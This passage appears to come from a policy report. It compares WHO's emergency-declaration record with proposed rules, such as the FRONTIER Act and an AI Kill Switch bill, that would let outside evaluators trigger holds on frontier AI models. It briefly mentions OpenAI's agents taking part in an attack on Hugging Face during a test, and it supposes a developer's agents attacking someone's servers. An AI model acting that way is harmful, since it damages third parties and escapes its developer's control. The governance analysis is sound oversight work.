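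In January 2020 Tedros convened the committee much sooner, about three weeks after WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether the new coronavirus was an emergency. Several members thought it was too early to declare one, partly because the regulations allowed only a yes or a no. The committee met again on 30 January and agreed that it was an emergency, and Tedros declared one that day. Confirmed cases in China had risen from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700 in about a week, though wider testing explained some of the increase.

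The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which governments had asked WHO to set up, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January. It also criticised the many countries that spent February waiting to see what would happen. Their delay was longer than WHO's and may have led to more deaths, since a declaration on 22 January would have achieved little if governments had ignored it for a month.

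The committee had also been slow to support an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In June 2019, although the virus had just reached Uganda, it decided for the third time that the outbreak did not meet all the criteria, according to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*. Tedros declared an emergency the following month.

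On 15 May 2026, Congo announced another Ebola outbreak, caused by Bundibugyo virus, a species with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) shows that Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency on 17 May, after consulting Congo and Uganda. He said in allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* that no Director-General had ever declared one before convening the committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

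| Outbreak | First official report | Emergency declared | Days between | Deaths reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | More than 900 |
| Ebola, Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | More than 1,600 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 170 in China |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | At least 80, mostly suspected |

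The two-day figure makes the system look somewhat faster than it was, because the virus had already spread widely before anyone identified it. On 16 May, WHO had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Congo's Ituri province but 246 suspected ones. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak. Tedros saw this uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas several committee members had wanted to wait when the evidence was uncertain in January 2020.

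### The new alert level

The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) took effect in September 2025. They allow the Director-General to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level than an ordinary international emergency. A disease qualifies if it requires rapid international action and is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle and causing substantial social or economic disruption.

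The committee was divided in January 2020 because some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency. They needed a lower alert level, but governments added a higher one, which does not solve that problem. An earlier draft included an "early action alert" for events that were not yet emergencies, according to Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer*, but governments left it out of the final amendments. A review committee had already warned that an intermediate level would not make countries act on WHO's advice.

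The higher level may still make an ordinary emergency easier to declare. In May 2026 Tedros could call the Ebola outbreak an emergency while saying that it was not a pandemic emergency. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* reported that the committee rated the global risk low and the regional risk high. With only one level, a declaration might have sounded as if WHO were comparing the outbreak to COVID-19.

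### What governments did with WHO's advice

WHO's temporary recommendations are not binding. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a government can impose stricter measures if it justifies them on public health grounds and notifies WHO within 48 hours, but it should revise them if WHO finds them unjustified. WHO cannot fine a government that refuses.

In its statement of 17 May, WHO advised every country to keep its borders open and avoid restricting travel and trade. It argued that closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings and make it harder to get help to the affected area. In its formal recommendations five days later, WHO again advised against denying entry to travellers from the affected countries (WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)).

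Several governments did the opposite within two weeks. The United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. Canada banned residents of the three countries for 90 days, and Bahrain suspended entry for 30 days, according to MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*. In October the US government extended its travel notice for another 30 days, over objections from WHO's regional director for Africa.

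The effects of these restrictions are harder to show. Völkerrechtsblog cites studies of past outbreaks in which travel restrictions delayed the spread of disease without preventing it, and warns that countries may hide future outbreaks if reporting one leads to a ban. But Uganda also closed its border with Congo for four weeks, with exceptions for food and emergency workers, and later contained its own outbreak. This doesn't prove that the closure helped, since Uganda was also tracing and isolating cases, but the country did not obviously suffer for ignoring this part of WHO's advice.

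Failing to carry out the rest of the advice probably did more damage. WHO had asked Congo to monitor every contact of a known patient for 21 days. By 5 October contact tracing had reached 80 per cent, below the 95 per cent health officials consider necessary, according to *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan* (2026). Fighting made the work dangerous, and thousands of community health workers had lost their jobs because of cuts to US aid. In August The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) called for more money and better coordination.

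WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee met again that month and that Tedros accepted its advice that the emergency should continue. By 17 November there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). The declaration came faster than in 2014, 2019 or 2020, but the outbreak still became one of the deadliest Ebola epidemics on record. It might have been worse had the warning been slower, but speed could not replace the people and money needed to act on the warning.

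### What AI developers could borrow

An agreed charter would be the easiest practice to transfer to AI development. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met its automated-research threshold, whereas CAIRO6 set numerical stopping rules before anyone knew the results. A developer and its evaluators could similarly agree before a test which results would justify a pause. They would also need to agree how often to test, because an evaluator who runs the same test on every new checkpoint and reports the worst score will eventually find an alarming result by chance.

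O'Brien–Fleming boundaries would often be the wrong choice for that charter. Suppose Halden's evaluator examined her results after every twelve of the sixty graduates. Even if the first six with the model all succeeded and the first six without it all failed, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, below the first boundary of 4.56. That boundary is far stricter than the EU panel's standard for an alert, and too strict for a decision to delay Halden's release by a month.

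Privileged access would also help. ATHENIAN's organisers depend on its monitors because the monitors can see trial results that the organisers can't. But at an AI company, the developer normally knows more than the evaluator and can always say so. An evaluator could partly reverse this by running its own tests and keeping the questions secret until it delivers its judgement.

Both fields also specify who receives the experts' advice. A trial committee advises its steering committee, and the Emergency Committee advises the Director-General. CAIRO6's requirement to tell an ethics committee about rejected advice is especially useful because it prevents anyone from overruling the experts quietly. A developer could notify its board in the same way. Warnings should pass through few stages, though, because each extra one gives someone a chance to soften them. In CompARE, for example, the monitors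 report to the trial's management group, which passes their findings to the steering committee.

Graded levels of warning would let experts speak before they were sure. The trial of plant-based diets allows four recommendations: continue, modify, suspend temporarily or stop. WHO's experience in January 2020 suggests that the most useful extra level is one below a full emergency, for cases in which experts would otherwise say nothing. That level would need to trigger its own response, such as a meeting or another test, or it would have the weakness that WHO's reviewers predicted.

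Clinical trials rely on a defined outcome and a comparison group, both of which are mostly missing in AI. Everyone counts an outcome such as death in much the same way, but METR and Anthropic could reasonably disagree about what "doubling" research progress meant. METR also had no comparable company that had worked without AI over the same months, so it could only compare Anthropic with its own past. Halden's weapons trial is an exception because it has both features, and a monitoring committee could review a study like that almost as it would a drug trial.

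Outside experts who warn AI developers need not be in as weak a position as WHO. States can ignore WHO because they are sovereign, but AI developers are companies, and governments can give them legal duties. Until a government does so, a developer that rejects an outside warning may have even less obligation to explain its decision than a country that closes its borders.

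## How to write a rule that turns an outside warning into action

A rule for acting on outside warnings must specify whose warnings count, what evidence they must contain, who receives them, how soon the recipient must respond, what happens in the meantime and who can lift a restriction. Anthropic and OpenAI have not settled these points for unsolicited warnings. The most detailed published answers are in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but a company could copy several of its provisions into its own framework.

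### The choices a rule must make

A developer that had to react to every warning would soon ignore them all, so the rule should name the bodies whose warnings count or set a test for them to pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers (those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years) would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show its independence from the AI industry. Each developer would still pick its own verifier, so a company's rule might also recognise bodies it did not choose, such as the EU's Scientific Panel. To give other outsiders a route, Halden could have one employee read warnings from anyone and pass the credible ones to a recognised body, which could adopt them as its own.

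The rule should require only evidence that an outsider can get. The Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that evaluators can usually question a model through its programming interface but not examine its internal workings. If the rule required proof, a developer could defeat a warning by withholding the records needed to prove it. For a short hold, the experts should only have to name the model and the threshold, give their facts and reasons, and estimate how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold. They should also say what would change their minds, so that Halden knows which test to run next. If Halden refuses them the records that would settle the question, the refusal can count as a reason to keep the hold.

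Evidence also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. It recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold. If warnings lapsed the same way, Halden could retrain its model slightly and declare the warning obsolete. The FRONTIER Act prevents this for government orders, which would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A company could similarly apply a warning to a model's successors until someone has tested them.

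The recipient of a warning should be someone who can restrict the model, with a deputy for when she is unavailable. Under the bill, developers would register three contacts, the first of whom would be responsible for receiving inquiries. Verifiers would send each report to the developer and a Commerce official at the same time, so no manager could withhold or delay it. Where no regulator is involved, sending a copy to the board would serve much the same purpose.

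The bill gives a developer 14 days to say what it will do about a regular report, but only seven for a supplemental report, which a verifier must send when new information overturns an earlier finding. In both cases the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate, and the developer must pass that opinion to the government.

A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed US framework in which government evaluators would test every frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators ran out of time. An understaffed agency would then have little effect. But if release had to wait until testing was finished, slow evaluators could hold up a safe model indefinitely. It would be fairer for delay to count against whoever causes it, so that the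 hold continues if Halden does not answer the warning and ends if the evaluator does not produce her evidence on time.

The hold can be narrow. Orders under the FRONTIER Act could apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. Halden might stop new staff from using its model but let the evaluation team continue, because without testing no one could find out whether the warning was right.

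Whoever imposes the hold should state at the start what would end it. The FRONTIER Act requires this of every order, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to lift an order once the developer met its conditions. Inside a company, the manager responsible for the launch should not be able to lift the hold alone, because she has the most to gain from deciding the warning was wrong.

### Four strengths of decision right

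The most important choice is what happens when the developer disagrees with the warning. There are four main options.

| Decision right | If the developer disagrees | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | It carries on | Experts can speak early, because little follows from a mistake | The developer can ignore them |
| Duty to comply or explain | It carries on, but must give written reasons by a deadline | A board, regulator or court can later examine the reasons | Poor reasons may satisfy the rule |
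| Automatic interim measure | A temporary restriction starts anyway, until a named officer lifts it | Someone has to take responsibility for continuing | False alarms cost money, and officers may start lifting holds by habit |
| Outside veto | It must stop until the outside body agrees | Commercial pressure inside the company cannot overrule the warning | The company cannot quickly correct the outsiders' mistakes |

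Suppose a warning about Halden's model arrives on a Friday evening and the launch is on Monday. If the warning is only advice, the chief executive may not read it until Tuesday, after the launch. Under a duty to comply or explain within 14 days, Halden can launch on Monday and send its explanation the following week. An automatic measure postpones the launch until a named officer signs a decision to go ahead. A veto can block the launch even if the officer signs.

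Requiring a developer to explain why it rejected outside advice suits questions that can wait, such as whether a framework needs better tests. When a launch is imminent, the requirement works only if the developer has to explain before launching. Some medical trials already have a version of this rule, which requires organisers to tell an ethics committee about advice they rejected.

An automatic measure is a good response to suspicion because it leaves the final decision with the developer but changes what happens if nobody decides. A veto is harder to justify for a private evaluator, which might have six staff on the case and no public mandate. It makes more sense for a government, which can give the developer a hearing and is accountable to voters and courts. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a verifier could not stop a model, but would have to refer any catastrophic risk it judged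 imminent to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold has a cost whether or not the warning is right, and a benefit only if it is. Let p be the probability that the warning is right and h the daily harm if it is. A hold prevents a share r of that harm and costs c per day. On average, the hold prevents p × r × h of harm each day, so it is worthwhile when

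p × r × h > c

The probability must therefore exceed c/(r × h). For a single catastrophe, h is the loss multiplied by the chance that it happens on a given day. For a €20 billion disaster with a one-in-a-thousand daily chance, h is €20 million a day.

In an illustrative case, a hold costs Halden 1 unit a day, a dangerous model would cause 20 units of harm a day, and the hold would prevent half of that harm. The minimum probability of the model being dangerous that would justify a hold is then 1/(0.5 × 20), or 10 per cent.

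Whether a warning reaches that level depends on how common dangerous models are and how often the experts are wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 models like Halden's, of which 5 per cent, or 50, are dangerous. The panel correctly warns about 80 per cent of the dangerous models, or 40, and wrongly warns about 10 per cent of the 950 safe ones, or 95. So 40 of its 135 warnings, about 30 per cent, are right. That is well above 10 per cent, so a warning justifies the hold. A measure that costs five times as much per day and prevents no more harm, such as withdrawing a product that customers rely on, would need a probability of 50 per cent, so a warning does not justify it.

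The result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate because there are so many more safe models to be wrong about.

| False-alarm rate | Chance that a warning is right | Enough for the hold (10%)? | Enough for withdrawal (50%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 30% | Yes | No |
| 20% | 17% | Yes | No |
| 40% | 9.5% | No | No |

In this example, a hold is worthwhile until the false-alarm rate reaches about 38 per cent, while withdrawal is worthwhile only if the rate is about 4 per cent or lower. A mediocre panel can therefore still justify a hold of a few days.

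A hold also gives Halden time to run a second test. Suppose this test is as accurate as the panel and Halden runs it on all 135 models that received a warning. It flags 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about 10 of the 95 safe ones. A model that fails both tests has about a 77 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify withdrawal. A model that passes the second test has about a 9 per cent chance, so Halden can lift the hold. This only works if the tests make different mistakes. If the harmless tasks in the first weapons trial were a poor guide to work in a real laboratory, repeating the trial with the same tasks would mostly repeat the error.

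### A timetable for fast and slow decisions

Developers can combine these decision rights by matching each one to the available evidence. Staff use their existing authority to contain an incident immediately. Outside experts can request a short hold on suspicion, and lasting restrictions require a full finding. The sample rule below takes its 14-day, 45-day and 90-day periods from the FRONTIER Act but uses them somewhat differently. The other times are illustrative.

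| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, if an incident is under way | On-call staff | Stop the job and cut its access, without waiting for outsiders |
| Hour 0 | Recognised outside body | Requests a hold on a named model and gives its reason to suspect a danger |
| Within 4 hours | Developer's duty officer | Acknowledges the request and starts the hold |
| Within 3 days | Chief executive and head of safety | Keep, narrow or lift the hold, and send written reasons to the board and the outside body |
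| Day 10 | Outside body | Submits a full written warning, or the hold ends |
| Day 24 | Developer | Complies with the warning or explains why not |
| Day 45 | The board, or a regulator with legal power | Imposes a lasting restriction on the basis of a full finding, or the hold ends |
| Every 90 days | The same board or regulator | Renews the restriction on fresh evidence, or lifts it |

If Halden's evaluator requested a hold six weeks before the planned release, the process would end by day 45, at most three days after that date. A mistaken warning would cost Halden very little, because the model would not have been on sale during those six weeks anyway. The same request on the eve of the launch could cost Halden 45 days of sales. Developers therefore have a good reason to give evaluators early access.

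The two executives could lift the hold on the third day, and the outside body could then take its evidence to the board or a regulator. The outside body should not be able to request another hold on the same facts. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order unless the circumstances had materially changed.

Some judgements will take longer than 45 days. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, for example, took 11 weeks. For an early warning threshold like that one, the rule could instead require the developer to start strengthening its security and monitoring once there is a credible suspicion that it has been crossed, while the study continues.

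### Who has proposed outside triggers

Proposals differ mainly in who would make the final decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) leaves several possibilities open. Its risk thresholds specify how likely a given harm may be, as US aviation rules do when they limit the most serious failures to one in a billion flight-hours. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or run further tests with outside evaluators. But Koessler and his colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a risk threshold alone to determine the decision. For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do.

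Proposals for auditing focus on producing trustworthy findings. Brundage and colleagues want regular audits, with extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Their eight design principles do not include a power to stop a model. Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory independent evaluation before each release to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" The answer would matter little if the developer could release the model regardless. Hatheway made that criticism in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) of a government plan to examine models without necessarily being able to block them.

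The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed on new findings. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

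The bill would give verifiers 72 hours to refer an imminent danger, but neither its provision on referrals nor its provision on provisional orders sets a deadline for the Secretary's decision. The EU's rules require the AI Office to decide within two weeks but do not require it to explain a decision to do nothing. A good rule would combine the EU's deadline with the bill's duty to give written reasons.

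"Imminent" is also a demanding standard. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

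Other proposals would involve the courts. Under the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, if a verifier found a product too dangerous, an attorney general could ask a judge to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's blueprint, would also have the government go to court to halt development, internal use or outside use. Involving a judge better protects the developer against a politically motivated order, but the judge may not understand the evidence quickly enough to prevent harm.

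A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. It would require developers to keep the technical means to stop a model and cut off its users, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered that attack. The bill applies to systems offered to others and to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and the model was unreleased. A rule meant to catch dangers early has to include internal models.

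Officials have already intervened without such a law. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and requested a temporary delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. This would also protect developers, who would get written reasons, a hearing and an end date.

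Under coordinated pausing, developers would agree in advance that if an evaluator found a particular danger in one participant's model, all of them would pause similar work until they had suitable safeguards. The first company to receive a warning would then be at less of a disadvantage. The agreement would have to define "similar work" narrowly, or a cyberattack risk found in one company's model could halt another's medical research. It might also need government approval, since competition authorities tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back products.

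The best-known calls for a joint halt are much broader. PauseAI (2024) proposed a global pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development and enforce bans on large training runs. Under either plan, developers would stop before anyone had warned about a particular model.

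Binding US rules may take time. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, but Trahan had not published the text of her revisions by 26 November. Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP expects them to struggle to legislate as fast as the technology changes. President Trump has also resisted measures that might hinder the industry.

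### Objections to binding triggers

False alarms would be common. In the illustrative example, 95 of every 135 holds would turn out to be unnecessary. The policy would still be worthwhile, because the 135 ten-day holds would cost 1,350 units and prevent 4,000 units of harm. But the developer would bear most of the cost while the public received most of the benefit, so developers will probably resist such a rule even when it is good for society. This is an argument for putting it into law. Publishing each outside body's record of right and wrong warnings would help show which bodies' warnings should trigger an automatic response.

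Capture by the developer is a more serious problem, because it can make a rule useless without anyone breaking it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers. They also want a body to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Funding evaluators from a levy on the whole industry and having the regulator assign them would be better still. This would not remove every conflict of interest, since evaluators may hope to work for a developer later, but a company could no longer punish a critical evaluator by hiring another.

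Companies also worry that warnings will leak secrets or show criminals which model to steal. A request for a hold can be confidential and omit technical details, since the duty officer needs only the name of the model and the suspected danger. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests and let developers redact the public versions, with a description of what they removed and why. Officials who thought a redaction too broad could have it reviewed within 30 days. Companies therefore have good reason to limit what the public sees, but they can do so without preventing evaluators from contacting the people who can act.

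The objection about rivals is partly right, because a hold prevents less harm when a competitor offers the same capability. Suppose Halden's model helps novices make weapons, and a competitor will soon offer the same help. A hold might then prevent only a tenth of the harm instead of half. The formula's minimum probability rises from 10 to 50 per cent, so the panel's warning is no longer enough. But if the danger is that Halden's own agents will attack someone's servers, stopping them prevents that harm whatever the competitor does. Koessler and colleagues, like Stelling and colleagues, worry that companies that measure risk against their rivals may all become more reckless. A ten-day hold would rarely decide a race between companies, though a pause of several months might.

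An outside trigger could also make it unclear who is responsible. If the evaluator has raised no objection, Halden's executives may treat her silence as approval, while she assumes they have done their own checks. The rule should state that the absence of a warning does not count as approval, and the officer who approves a release or lifts a hold should sign the decision. The FRONTIER Act avoids one version of the problem by giving the Secretary sole authority over emergency orders. The Secretary must consult the official in charge of AI security but does not need that official's agreement.

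The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators may soften their findings if the consequences are severe. An evaluator who is 30 per cent sure of a danger might say so if the warning leads to a ten-day hold, but use vaguer words if it could shut down a product worth billions. Wijk and colleagues admitted that they had a similar worry about discouraging future invitations, even though their report could not stop anything. Graded consequences reduce this pressure because an early warning does not commit anyone to a permanent ban.

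The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers another incentive to be frank. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved unsafe, unless it had reported the weakness, had recommended adequate corrections and could show that the developer had failed to make them. This might lead some verifiers to report every conceivable fault to protect themselves. The bill would also shield verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, but that protection doesn't appear to cover a developer's claim over a mistaken warning. A verifier deciding whether to ask for a hold would probably fear a lawsuit from the developer more than one over a catastrophe.

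Finally, nobody can estimate these probabilities well. Koessler and colleagues consider this the main limitation of risk thresholds, and add that companies can exploit the uncertainty to produce conveniently low estimates. They suggest dividing a risk into stages, such as obtaining and then releasing a biological weapon, and asking different experts about each stage, so that one optimistic expert can't determine the result. A rule for short holds also needs much less precision than one for permanent bans. If three experts put the chance at 15, 30 and 60 per cent, their estimates differ by a factor of four, but all three exceed a 10 per cent threshold for a hold.

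When even that range is in doubt, Newman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, which here would mean starting the hold at a somewhat lower probability. The developer can then record how each warning turned out and adjust the threshold, which is close to Karnofsky's advice to adopt rough commitments and revise them often. A company that releases a model while a warning is outstanding has judged the risk to be low enough, even if it refused to choose a number.
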